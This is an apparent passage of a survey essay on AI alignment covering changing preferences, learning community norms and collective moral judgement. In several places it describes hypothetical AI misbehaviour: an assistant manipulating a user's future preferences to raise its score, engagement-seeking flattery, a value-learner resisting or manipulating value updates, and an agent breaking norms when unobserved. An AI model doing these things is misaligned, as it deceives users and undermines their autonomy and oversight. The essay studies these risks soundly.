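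The selves' preferences also need to be measured on a common scale. Suppose present Alice feels no more strongly than before but uses bigger numbers, scoring fast food at 12 and salad at 3. Fast food now scores higher overall, by 6.9 to 5.6. Pettigrew considers fixing this with a zero–one rule, which scores each self's worst option as 0 and best as 1. With Alice's original weights, the two options then tie at 0.5, because the rule ignores that past Alice cared much more about the choice than future Alice will.

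Pettigrew designed this rule for people making their own decisions. A machine that maximises the weighted total can raise it by changing the scores a future self will give. Suppose the assistant soothes Alice's worries so well that tomorrow she will score the fast food at 9 and the salad at 3. Fast food then wins by 6.7 to 3.9, and both totals still appear to take every self into account. A designer could prevent this by fixing future Alice's scores in advance, but would first have to decide which possible future Alice to use.

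### How each life feels to the person living it

In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they stay single. They will regret either choice, so avoiding regret can't guide them. Bykvist answers that a person should count how they feel about a life while leading it, not how they would have felt about a life they never led.

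Suppose that if you marry, you will rate your marriage at 5 and single life at 7. If you stay single, you will rate single life at 3 and marriage at 8. Bykvist's rule counts only your rating of the life you are living, so it compares the 5 with the 3 and ignores the 7 and the 8. Under this rule you should marry, even though you will then wish you had stayed single. The rule also avoids an odd result of ParetoUD, in which a version of Bob who never exists can veto a documentary.

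In the later paper *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist warns that theories of this kind can become incoherent. Suppose that your desires determine what is good for you and your preferences determine what is better for you. Suppose also that if you were married, you would like your marriage but prefer to be single, and if you were single, you would dislike being single. Marriage is then good for you and single life is bad for you, yet by your married preferences the bad life is better than the good one.

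Bykvist's rule has another weakness when a machine makes the choice. The rule is about what is prudent for people to choose for themselves, and a choice can be prudent for Bob without anyone else having the right to make it for him. By Bob's own ratings, he would be better off as a conspiracy theorist. His case seems objectionable mainly because of how he would come to enjoy the videos.

### How the change came about

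Two people may adopt the same new value, one by thinking about good evidence and the other because someone lied to them. None of the rules so far can distinguish these cases, because they depend only on what a person prefers and when. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) begins a series of essays on this problem by arguing that values are malleable. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. On this view, the chatbot that keeps Charlie's unhealthy thinking in place may be doing something wrong even though it changes nothing.

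What makes a change in preferences legitimate is hard to define. One natural criterion is that the person must be able to see what is influencing them, question it and resist it. This would rule out lies and most manipulation. But it would also rule out a child learning to love books, because the child could not question the process, and it could accept the changes in a thoughtful adult who knowingly joins a cult.

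We could instead ask people what they want to want. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness in everything, but he would like to care a little more about frivolity. He expects that he will if he spends more time with his friend Gail, who has the balance right. A friend or assistant who encouraged this would be changing his preferences in a direction he has chosen. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such *meta-preferences* to their model by letting a reward function score changes to the reward function. In their current model, Bob can object to the videos but has no direct way to object to becoming someone who likes them.

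The philosopher Voorhoeve agrees that having the preferences one wants to have is central to human life, but points out that these meta-preferences can change too. If Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, he may also become glad to be one. We then have to choose between his old and new meta-preferences, which is the original problem again. Meta-preferences are therefore most useful when they are more stable than the preferences they concern, as they are for a smoker who has wanted to quit for twenty years.

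A government that nudges its citizens faces the same difficulty. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off as judged by themselves. Paul and Sunstein later noted that if a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, the person may approve of the nudge afterwards only because the experience changed them. Pettigrew (2022) discusses this problem in *Nudging for changing selves*.

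### Five constraints

Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue its best estimate of someone's well-being, but only in ways that meet five conditions:

- **Inner coherence.** The system must not cause too much conflict between the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values. If D_t measures the conflict at time t, then Σ_t γ^t · D_t must stay below a set limit.
- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back at the end, the person must not strongly prefer some readily available alternative to what happened.
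- **Bounded influence.** The expected preferences must stay close to those under a baseline policy π_0. If Δ_t is the distance between them, then Σ_t Δ_t ≤ B, and no single Δ_t may exceed δ_max.
- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences must not be expected to grow.
- **Empowerment.** The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

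Kanwal and Tran also call these conditions meta-preferences, but designers would set the limits, so the limits may not match what a particular person wants to want. *Constructive Alignment* contains no experiments and leaves open how to measure conflict or distance, which baseline to use and how strict the limits should be. Four familiar kinds of influence show how much depends on those choices.

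**Education** changes people a lot, and intentionally. Even a good tutor would exceed a tight limit on influence if the baseline were no teaching at all. Kanwal and Tran therefore suggest a human tutor as the baseline, which lets an AI tutor do what a good teacher does. Reflective endorsement is weak evidence here, because people often approve of their upbringing, even when it was closer to indoctrination. Epistemic integrity would rule out teaching falsehoods, but it applies only to facts, so it wouldn't stop a tutor from instilling a contentious moral view. Meta-preferences help with adult students, such as Callard's aspiring music lover, but a five-year-old may not have any about reading.

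Therapy often makes things harder before it makes them easier. Suppose Charlie's inner conflict would stay at 2 per week for 50 weeks without treatment. With treatment, it would rise to 5 for ten weeks and then fall to 0.5 for the other forty. If every week counts equally, the total is 100 without treatment and 70 with it. If each week counts for 10% less than the one before, the totals are about 20 and 34, and the coherence condition now favours leaving Charlie untreated. Charlie's own meta-preferences are a better guide if he came to therapy to change, but they are less helpful if his illness has convinced him that he doesn't deserve to change.

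A no-intervention baseline works worst for addiction. An assistant that gets someone off a drug moves their preferences far from what they would have been without its help. Since a policy must meet every condition, a strict limit on influence would forbid the treatment even if it improved both the person's options and their inner coherence. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that such a baseline is insufficient for addiction, violence and discrimination. A designer could use a good doctor as the baseline instead, but would first have to decide that the doctor's influence is legitimate. The case for treating an unwilling addict rests mostly on their wish to be free of the craving. A contented addict has no such wish, so applying Ammann's distinction would require explaining why their contentment doesn't count.

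Flattery can pass the test of reflective endorsement, because a flattered person may be happy with how things went. Epistemic integrity rules out compliments that give people false beliefs about themselves, but a flatterer can also be truthful and mention only the good parts. The sum in the influence condition should detect many small pushes in the same direction, if someone can measure them. It may be easier to ask whether the influence would still work if the person knew its purpose. A tutor can usually explain their aim without undermining it, but most flattery would stop working if the assistant said, "I praise you so that you will keep using me."

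### A target that the machine can move

Armstrong (2015) pointed out in *Motivated Value Selection* that learning values is different from learning facts. A machine that is still learning its values already has some, and these may give it a reason to resist new ones or manipulate the learning process. Armstrong showed how to solve this for machines that hold a probability distribution over utility functions, but noted that this design may be too restrictive. Even a machine that never resists new values can have a problem if its goal is to give people whatever they want.

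Suppose a very capable assistant aims to give Alice what she wants, and it learns that her wants depend partly on what it tells her and whom it encourages her to meet. It could lead her to care most about her health, her cooking or her friends, and then give her what she wanted. Each outcome would count as success, so the goal doesn't determine which one to bring about, unless the assistant prefers the wants that are easiest to satisfy, which would be worse. More data about Alice wouldn't help, because the assistant may already know how she would respond to everything it could do.

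An assistant whose goal is "whatever Alice wants" keeps the same goal when Alice's preferences change. So even if an intelligent agent will protect its goals from change, as people sometimes argue, that would not safeguard her preferences. The problem would also extend beyond persuasion if future drugs, implants or genetic engineering could more directly alter what people want.

One reply is to forbid methods that damage people, such as lies, terror and addiction, and to disregard any wants they produce. This would exclude the worst outcomes but leave a lot undecided, since many harmless upbringings and friendships lead to different values. Using Alice's wants from before the assistant arrived would hold her to her old wants, which would also give little guidance on things she hadn't encountered yet. Averaging her wants over several years only slows the assistant's influence, because steady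 pressure eventually moves the average too.

A designer could instead add a penalty that grows as Alice's values move away from where they started, or from some broader standard of what humans care about. Unlike averaging, this keeps pulling her back. But someone has to choose the penalty's strength, and if it is too strong, Alice's younger self can permanently overrule her later self, whereas the Russian's wife could have decided to break her promise.

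Others are more optimistic. They expect that a machine clever enough to reshape Alice's values would also be clever enough to notice the problem and not simply go along with whatever she wanted at each moment. It might stop and ask her what to do. This is plausible if its designers gave it a reason to care about how her values change. If they told it only to satisfy her current wants, noticing the problem would give it no reason to stop, and even if it did ask her, it could influence her answer.

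It may also help to separate what Alice wants for its own sake from what she wants as a means to something else. An assistant could keep her ultimate ends fixed and let everything else change as she learns. For example, when she learns that a salad dressing is unhealthy, she stops buying it but still wants to be healthy. But people can rarely sort their wants so neatly, and some people want their ultimate ends to change. Giang values seriousness for its own sake, so an assistant that protected his ultimate ends would keep him away from Gail.

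## Teaching machines to read a community's norms

An assistant that knew exactly what Alice wanted would still have to deal with other people. If she asks it to get her money back from a shop, she probably won't add that it mustn't threaten the cashier or forge a receipt. She expects it to know this, as a human helper would, because the people around her enforce rules against both. *Norms* are rules about acceptable conduct that the members of a group enforce, formally or informally.

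### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with contracts. An ideal contract would set what a worker earns for every action in every possible situation, but nobody can write one. People can't foresee everything, writing down what they do foresee takes time, and courts can't enforce terms that depend on facts they can't check. Even a contract that looks complete has gaps. If a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

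Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider misspecified rewards routine and largely unavoidable. They suggest that designers learn from economists, who know that rewarding whatever is easy to measure can backfire. A school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a self-driving car with a strong reward for speed may stop making room for other drivers if its designers have no reliable way to reward courtesy.

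Their main proposal comes from law. In an example by Amodei and colleagues, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later, someone puts a vase of water in its usual path. Breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward, so the robot knocks it over. A person paid per box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases, would walk around it. The worker's contract has an *implied term* against breaking things. The employer could deduct the cost, fire the worker or warn other employers, and the worker would probably feel guilty too. Both sides know in advance that law and custom will fill such gaps in the contract.

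A rule about vases wouldn't solve the robot's problem. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody will care about the vase. But if the vase is sacred, the patients themselves may believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want the machine to predict what the community would judge wrongful in the circumstances, and to count that as a cost. One simple way to write this is

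R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − w · P(the community would condemn a in s),

where R is the reward that the designer wrote and w is the weight of condemnation. Suppose the direct route saves time worth 2 points and w is 50. If there is a 90% chance that people would condemn breaking the vase, the expected cost is 45 and the robot goes around. If the boxes contain the medical equipment and the chance is only 2%, the expected cost is 1 and the robot goes straight ahead.

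Learning each person's θ would not give the robot this information. Suppose everyone in an office would rather not wear a tie, but they all wear one because they expect comments from the others. An assistant that averaged their tastes would advise a new colleague to leave the tie at home, and the colleague would be the only person without one. Norms emerge from how the members of a group respond to each other, so a list of what each member likes doesn't capture them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that some apparent preferences come from predicting those responses. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that observed these employees dressing every morning might wrongly infer that they like wearing ties.

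### Norms as patterns of enforcement

This argument relies on a theory of norms by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and the political scientist Barry Weingast. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an agenda published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains the theory. Most theories of norms are about why people obey them, but this one is about why people *punish* violations. If people reliably punish the same actions, self-interest is enough to make others avoid those actions.

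The theory's two main ingredients are a shared classification of actions as punishable or not, and punishment by third parties, meaning people the violation didn't harm. Punishment here includes mockery, criticism and refusing to do business with someone. A norm is the stable pattern of behaviour that results.

Punishing people takes effort and may start a quarrel, so it isn't obvious why bystanders do it. They may like punishing wrongdoers, or they may expect criticism if they ignore a violation. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that punishing can also signal continued support for the group's rules and so help prevent the rules from collapsing.

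Bystanders also need to agree on what to punish. A small band can settle this by talking, but a larger society needs a recognised authority, such as a court. Hadfield and Weingast showed that people act on its rulings only if the authority is clear, stable and neutral, among other things. Such an authority also lets norms change without disorder. For example, a legislature can require seat belts, and after a period of adjustment people treat the new rule like the old ones.

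A machine can't learn a community's norms from its written rules alone. It also has to find out what happens to people who break each rule. Drivers in one town may routinely exceed the speed limit a little without anyone objecting, while drivers in another get fined for it.

### Silly rules

A machine that learns a community's norms will find that people enforce many rules with no obvious use. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule *silly* if obeying it gives nobody else a direct material benefit. They stress that such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

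One example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Ethnographers found that Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke the feathers as well as the wood, and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips the men carried 402 arrows and used nine, since they shot most of their game with shotguns. A machine that learned arrow-making by working out what makes an arrow fly might leave out the smoke and use bright feathers. One Awá man does make unusually long arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. The ethnographers describe him as the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

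To explain how useless rules could be useful together, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model in which each round goes as follows:

1. Each member decides whether to stay in the group. Those who leave get nothing from then on.
2. The others pair up at random. Some members always punish violations and the rest never do. Punishers pay a small cost, c, to show that they are punishers.
3. One member of each pair becomes the possible victim and the other the bystander. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
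4. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when the outsider doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing.
5. Members update their estimates of how many punishers there are.

Leaving aside c, staying in the community is worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers. Silly rules add interactions without replacing important ones, so if 90% of interactions involve silly rules, members see ten times as many bystanders as they would without them. This gives them evidence about enforcement at no risk to themselves.

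Suppose a member's initial belief is equivalent to having met 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, so their estimate is 60%. After they see one bystander who doesn't punish, the estimate falls to 1.2/3 = 40%, and they may leave a group that was worth staying in. If they instead see ten bystanders, six of whom punish, the estimate is 7.2/12 = 60%, and it rests on much more evidence.

If c is zero, members' loss from uncertainty about enforcement approaches zero as the share of silly interactions, d, approaches 1. In the proof, a member watches 1/√(1 − d) interactions before deciding whether to stay. On average, √(1 − d) of these involve important rules, and the member can gain or lose only in those. When d is 0.9999, the member watches 100 interactions, of which an average of only 0.01 involve important rules.

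The researchers then simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members at each setting, with c above zero:

| Situation | Punishers | Members' initial belief | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | 60%, held firmly | Groups shrink and collapse more often when c is high. |
| False alarm | 60% | 60%, held weakly | Groups survive better when c is low. With 90% silly rules, about 75% lasted 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. |
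| Real decline | 40% | 60%, held weakly | Groups collapse sooner when c is low, which spares members further losses. |

A calculation explains the first result. If c is 0.02 and 90% of interactions are silly, a punisher loses 0.2 for every important interaction. They have a 50% chance of being the victim in that interaction, and a victim gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so it is worth only 0.1 to them and they do better to leave.

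The model assumes that anyone who punishes silly violations also punishes important ones. In a real office, the person who complains about missing ties may ignore theft, and then enforcement of the dress code is not evidence that theft will be punished. The simulations therefore show how silly rules could help a group, but not that this is why societies have them.

The distinction matters for machines even if the explanation is wrong. Important rules usually vary between places for a reason, but silly rules may vary without one, so a machine in a new country should expect an unfamiliar dress code more than tolerance of dangerous driving. And when a machine can't obey every rule, it should break the silly ones first, just as a guest at a formal dinner should shout if they smell smoke.

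Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also suggest that if many machines, such as self-driving cars, ignored silly rules, people might lose some of the evidence they use to judge whether others still enforce the important ones.

### A newcomer that has to find the rule

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have *normative competence*, the ability to learn which norms a group enforces by observing and taking part, and to act on those norms. Three AI agents answered difficult multiple-choice questions, discussing each one for three rounds. Two of them knew a norm that was hidden from the newcomer, a small model called Gemma-3 4B. When the newcomer's message broke the norm, the other two replied only "No response," but when it complied, they shared their reasoning, which helped the newcomer answer correctly. Over 50 questions, the newcomer moved from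 mostly watching to mostly taking part.

The researchers used 48 norms that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. One requires every message to include a lightning-bolt emoji, another requires every message to end with "klomble", and a third replaces "therefore" with "plok".

A newcomer that could remember only its last ten debates rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy stayed below 0.3. Using Claude Sonnet, a frontier model, didn't solve the problem. The newcomer's instructions were to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others wouldn't engage, but they didn't mention that there might be a rule, so it may have failed partly because it wasn't looking for one. Human newcomers often get no warning either, so the omission is a fair part of the test.

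Wynn and colleagues then added a *normative module*, a second model that edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

- **Direct Edit** changes the message to match the patterns in the other agents' conversations.
- **Infer + Edit** first describes the norm in words and then applies the description.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps track of what each agent seems to believe about the norm and how it enforces it.
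- **Contrastive** compares messages that follow the norm with messages that led to a refusal.

All four helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best on average, following the norm 61% of the time. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. Norms that only required adding a symbol or phrase were the easiest, at 61%, while those that required an exact count averaged 17%. Some of the differences are hard to explain by any understanding of norms. For example, with Direct Edit, Qwen followed the rule "begin with gramblix" 62% of the time but "begin with zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

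These scores combine the ability to identify a norm with the ability to follow it. A model might correctly work out that messages must use the word "true" exactly twice, but then miscount and break the norm.

Another test examined whether newcomers could tell norms from habits. The researchers gave individual background agents habits that nobody enforced, such as adding a star to every message. Newcomers that followed the norm better also copied more of these habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. One module correctly inferred that messages needed a lightning bolt, but its description also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

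It is hardly surprising that Direct Edit copied habits, since it was instructed to match the patterns it observed. The results for the Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules are more informative, because they were designed to examine the refusals. They copied fewer habits but still copied many, even though they could have detected that an agent without the habit still got full replies.

Finally, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the background agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, so that copying a habit left less room for the rest of the message. The newcomer and its module were told about the limit, so a module that recognised the sonnet as optional should have left it out. Instead, accuracy and norm-following fell steeply with nearly every combination of model and module. Both fell by more than half even for Gemma 4 31B, the best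 of the models. Young children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them to be norms, but they copy fewer when copying has a drawback.

### What invented norms can show about real ones

When a language model advises someone to walk around a vase, it may have inferred this from the situation, or it may be repeating what it learned from stories about broken vases. Testing the model on invented norms rules out the second explanation. These tests also resemble real use, because workplaces and online forums have local rules that appear in no training data, and rules can change after training ends.

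But they also remove clues that real newcomers rely on. Breaking a real norm often hurts or embarrasses someone, which a newcomer can see. Newcomers can also ask a colleague, or guess one rule from another. For example, someone who sees everyone address the director by title can guess that they shouldn't put their feet on the director's desk, but knowing about "plok" wouldn't help anyone guess "klomble". The 48 norms all concern the wording of messages, and two agents enforce them without exception, whereas real people enforce norms inconsistently.

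A model that fails to learn "plok" may therefore still be careful with vases, but the failure is a reason to doubt that its good behavior in familiar places will carry over to a community it has never encountered. Stronger models may also do better, since the models that ran the modules were fairly small and the largest did best by a wide margin, though even the largest followed exact-count norms only 28% of the time.

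### Do people calculate or continue a pattern?

In Hadfield and Weingast's theory, people calculate the downsides of punishment. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that people mostly behave more like a language model. In their theory, people ask themselves, usually without noticing, what someone like them does in a situation like this, and then continue the pattern their memories and culture suggest.

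Both theories define norms by enforcement. For Leibo and colleagues, a *convention* is behaviour that people repeat because of precedent, and a *sanction* is anything that expresses social approval or disapproval. Behaviour is *normative* when strangers share a convention of sanctioning that encourages it. The theories differ on how sanctions work. In Hadfield and Weingast's theory, sanctions are penalties that people try to avoid, while in Leibo and colleagues' theory they are mainly information. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, your friend learns what people expect of prime ministers, even though the prime minister will never hear of it and so isn't punished.

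In a later version, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) object that rational-choice theories, including Hadfield and Weingast's, need a modeller to supply the payoffs, and that small changes to those payoffs can reverse the result. This is a fair criticism of the silly-rules model, where the same rules can destroy a group or save it depending on c. They also claim that their theory is simpler because it needs no payoffs, but it does need a language model trained on the products of a whole culture. They acknowledge that it explains less about how that culture arose.

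The 2024 paper also questions whether alignment is the right goal. It argues that societies hold together despite lasting disagreements because they have ways of resolving conflicts, and that aligning everyone to one set of values could mean one group imposing its values on the rest. It also says that language models have made some old problems much easier. In 2016, researchers worried about how to write a reward function that would make a cleaning robot throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. A language model can already predict which of the two someone will come back for, and you can tell it to act like a human janitor.

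This is a good reply to part of the 2018 argument about contracts, since many implied terms now come with a model's training. It works less well for rules missing from the training data. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a population of pattern-completing agents will adopt its norms by observing sanctions. In *Reading the Room*, a language model with a memory of past debates mostly failed to do this, which counts against the simplest version of the conjecture. On the other hand, we would expect a system that continues patterns to copy the star along with the lightning bolt, since both are part of the pattern. To leave out the star, it has to give special weight to what triggers a refusal.

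### Can an optimiser respond to norms at all?

Under the formula for R′, a robot with w set at 50 would break the vase for 51 points, even if it were certain that everyone would condemn it. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that this kind of trade-off makes optimising systems incapable of responding to norms. The argument runs as follows:

1. To respond to norms, a system must treat some actions as impermissible, and not merely as expensive.
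2. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross such a line. The alarm that stops it can't be part of its ordinary calculations, because those may be what has gone wrong. Sarma compares the alarm to a watchdog timer, a device that resets a computer when its software hangs.
3. Training on human feedback combines all values into one number. If accuracy contributes 100 points and pleasing the user contributes 10, the system will give up accuracy whenever this earns 101 more points for pleasing the user.
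4. The trained system always produces a high-scoring output, so it never stops *because* going on is forbidden.
5. More training can't help. Teaching a model to refuse only adds weight to refusal, and a clever prompt can outweigh it.

The fourth step is doubtful. Training maximises a reward, but a finished language model doesn't normally calculate that reward when it answers. It picks words according to learned probabilities, and it can refuse and end the message. Sarma would call this refusal a trained tendency that enough pressure can overcome. That is true of current models, but often of people too. Sarma believes that people also have an alarm outside their calculations, but accepts that no outside observer could prove that a system has one. An observer could see only its absence, through failures such as flattery and made-up facts, and people produce those as well.

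Optimisation also doesn't have to trade every value off against the others. A designer can remove forbidden actions from the list before the system chooses the best one, so that no reward can make it choose them. Sarma regards such a filter as outside management of an instrument, not as the system governing itself. That difference may not matter much to the owner of the vase. The vase is also a poor candidate for an absolute rule, since most people would want the robot to break it if lives were at stake.

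Hadfield and Weingast's theory provides the best reply to Sarma, because its norms arise among self-interested maximisers, who learn what others punish, avoid it, and punish it themselves when that is worthwhile. If the theory is even roughly right, a group of maximisers can sustain norms without the kind of alarm Sarma describes. Sarma could answer that such agents respond only to incentives. This is a practical problem even for those who reject the rest of Sarma's argument, because an agent that obeys only to avoid punishment has no reason to obey when nobody will find out.

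### Competence, compliance and somewhere to ask

Hadfield and colleagues deal with this problem by distinguishing normative competence from *normative compliance*, which means following the community's rules even when a violation would probably go unpunished. They imagine an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer by price, quality and reliability, and that faces two situations the retailer's instructions don't cover. In the first, a supplier that has been delivering late offers to file a false safety report about the retailer's competitor in return for a new contract. In the second, a local official asks the agent to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election.

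Both definitions use a function C(s, a) that labels each action in each situation as permissible or not, and a second function that describes how others respond to violations. The agent knows neither function at first. It is *ε-competent* if, across a range of possible communities, it earns within ε of what it could have earned by knowing the norms from the start. If the only way to discover a rule is to break it, ε can't be zero. Compliance depends on *sanction regret*, which is how many more punishable actions the agent takes than one that follows the community's established pattern. If the supplier agent arranged one false report a month and nobody ever noticed, it could be perfectly competent, but its sanction regret would be 12 after a year, ignoring discounting.

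A competent agent must notice sanctions, including quiet ones such as a fall in orders, and work out which of its actions caused them. Wynn and colleagues' newcomers were bad at this. An agent should also know where to ask when it is unsure, so Hadfield and colleagues propose *Model Specification Institutions*, whose members would be chosen by democratic procedures, much as the law governs how courts select juries. These institutions would write standards, provide examples, and answer agents' questions as they arise. For a hard case, such as a supplier who has insulted a wealthy resident, the institution might consult a human jury or a model that predicts what the jury would decide.

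Hadfield and colleagues also want AI agents to help enforce norms, for instance by refusing to deal with companies that ignore court orders. Otherwise, as machines replace people as trading partners, companies would have less reason to obey such orders. But an agent that mistakes habits for norms would be a bad enforcer. It might stop buying from a supplier that didn't open its emails with a greeting, just because most other suppliers did.

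The agenda contains no experiments. Even an agent that met both definitions could do harm. In a town where shopkeepers refuse to serve a minority and shun anyone who does serve them, a competent agent would learn to refuse too, and a compliant one would do so even when nobody was watching. Hadfield and colleagues rely on democratic institutions, which should reflect everyone's equal worth, to classify such behaviour as wrong. Where those institutions don't classify it as wrong, neither definition would require the agent to disobey.

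## The part machines can play in how a society reaches moral judgements

A machine that learns the norms of a town where people shun a minority will learn to shun that minority too. To prevent this, someone has to conclude that the norms are wrong, and people often disagree about that. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that, because of such disagreement, designers should look for a fair process for choosing principles rather than for the true moral theory. Even someone who had found that theory, he argued, couldn't expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different views about how to live. A powerful machine that followed one doctrine would impose it on everybody who rejected it.

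People could look for principles they already share, even if their reasons differ. Human rights are a good candidate. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, and others because rights promote welfare. People could also ask what they would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", John Rawls's thought experiment in which nobody knows their own moral beliefs or place in society. Or they could debate and vote.

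All three leave many questions open. People agree more readily on a right not to be attacked than on a right to health care, but a ban on attacking people gives a machine no guidance in most situations. Jobin and colleagues examined 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that they converged on ideas such as fairness and transparency, but not on what these require. Gabriel also warned against tying machines too closely to present-day morality. Past societies accepted serious injustices, and ours may be doing the same, so people need to be able to change the principles later.

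### Four roles

The United States used public consultation to revise a difficult moral rule, its system for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain. Critics asked whether this was unfair to old people and neglected urgent cases. After many rounds of consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the process took 20 years, and they hope that AI could make such consultations faster.

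A machine could take part in at least four ways:

| Role | What the machine does | Who keeps authority | How people can revise a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Learns what people already think, such as which of two patients they would choose | Whoever decides whose judgements to record and how to use them | Collect new judgements and retrain the machine |
| Aggregating | Combines many people's rankings of possible rules into one result | Whoever sets the question, the electorate and the voting rule | Vote again, or change the voting rule |
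| Helping people deliberate | Asks questions, summarises arguments or drafts a compromise | The participants, who can reject the draft, and whoever acts on their conclusion | Reopen the discussion when someone has a new objection |
| Judging as a participant | Forms a view of its own, such as that the rule is unfair to old people | People, if the view is only advice; the machine, if it can act on the view | Overrule the advice, or stop the machine and undo what it did |

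A machine with normative competence partly records existing moral judgements, because it learns what a community already punishes. A model trained on labelled scenarios does the same, for example when it learns that pushing an elderly man in a wheelchair to the ground is "unacceptable". *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) points out that collections of such scenarios mostly contain simple cases with clear answers. A record of what people think also can't show whether they are right, since a machine trained on the judgements of slave owners would have learned to approve of slavery.

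### Adding up judgements

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that even if designers ask everyone and count the answers instead of relying on moral theory, someone still has to make moral decisions about who counts, what to ask and how to combine the answers.

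One example is a content moderation system that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child during the Vietnam War. The child, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, is still alive. In a vote of all the platform's users, her opinion would count for no more than a stranger's. Most voting rules treat voters alike to prevent favouritism, but many people would think she deserves a greater say. The wording of the question also matters, because "Should we show pictures of naked children?" would probably get a different answer from "Should we hide historic photographs of war?"

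Baum and Slavkovik show how much depends on the method of combination by giving each option pluses and minuses. Removing the photograph gets a plus for protecting children and a minus for suppressing a historical document. Leaving it up gets a minus for the child's dignity, a plus for public access and a plus for historical importance. If an option needs two pluses to be acceptable, only leaving the photograph up passes, but if a single minus rules an option out, neither passes.

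Votes cause similar trouble. Suppose three people rank the options of leaving the photograph up, blurring it and removing it:

- Ana prefers leaving it, then blurring it, then removing it.
- Ben prefers blurring it, then removing it, then leaving it.
- Chloe would rather remove it, but thinks that a blurred version falsifies history, so she ranks leaving it second and blurring it last.

Two of the three prefer leaving to blurring, two prefer blurring to removing, and two prefer removing to leaving, so whichever option the platform chooses, a majority would prefer another.

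Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The conditions are that the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in it does, that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and that no single person always gets their way.

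Designers therefore have to decide which condition to relax. Amartya Sen added that some decisions should belong to individuals, whatever the group thinks. For example, someone who objects to all nudity could set their own phone to block the photograph. Sen proved that even this modest liberty can conflict with a preference everyone shares.

Baum and Slavkovik want designers to state and defend their choices and leave them open to challenge, but they don't conclude that people should stop voting. Gabriel could accept most of this, since he also argues that engineers can't avoid moral questions. Their criticism is more damaging to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. A company picks the raters, writes their instructions and pools their answers, and it may never present any of this as a moral decision.

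### Asking which value is wiser

A vote also discards people's reasons. In an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave. The popular statements included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing", which give a chatbot very little guidance. Klingefjord and colleagues propose a *moral graph* instead, a map of which values people consider wiser in which situations. They build it as follows:

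1. A participant picks one of three difficult questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.
2. The language model GPT-4 interviews the participant about what they would pay attention to when answering. If they reply with a slogan, it asks about choices they have made themselves or people they admire.
3. GPT-4 turns the answers into a *values card*, a short list of things to attend to that matter for their own sake and not only as a means to something else. The participant can edit it.
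4. GPT-4 looks for pairs of cards where one value might improve on the other, and writes a story about someone who moves from one to the other.
5. Participants read three of these stories and say whether the person became wiser. If most say yes, the graph gains an arrow towards the wiser value for that kind of situation.
6. PageRank, an algorithm Google used to rank web pages, scores the values. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value with a high score.

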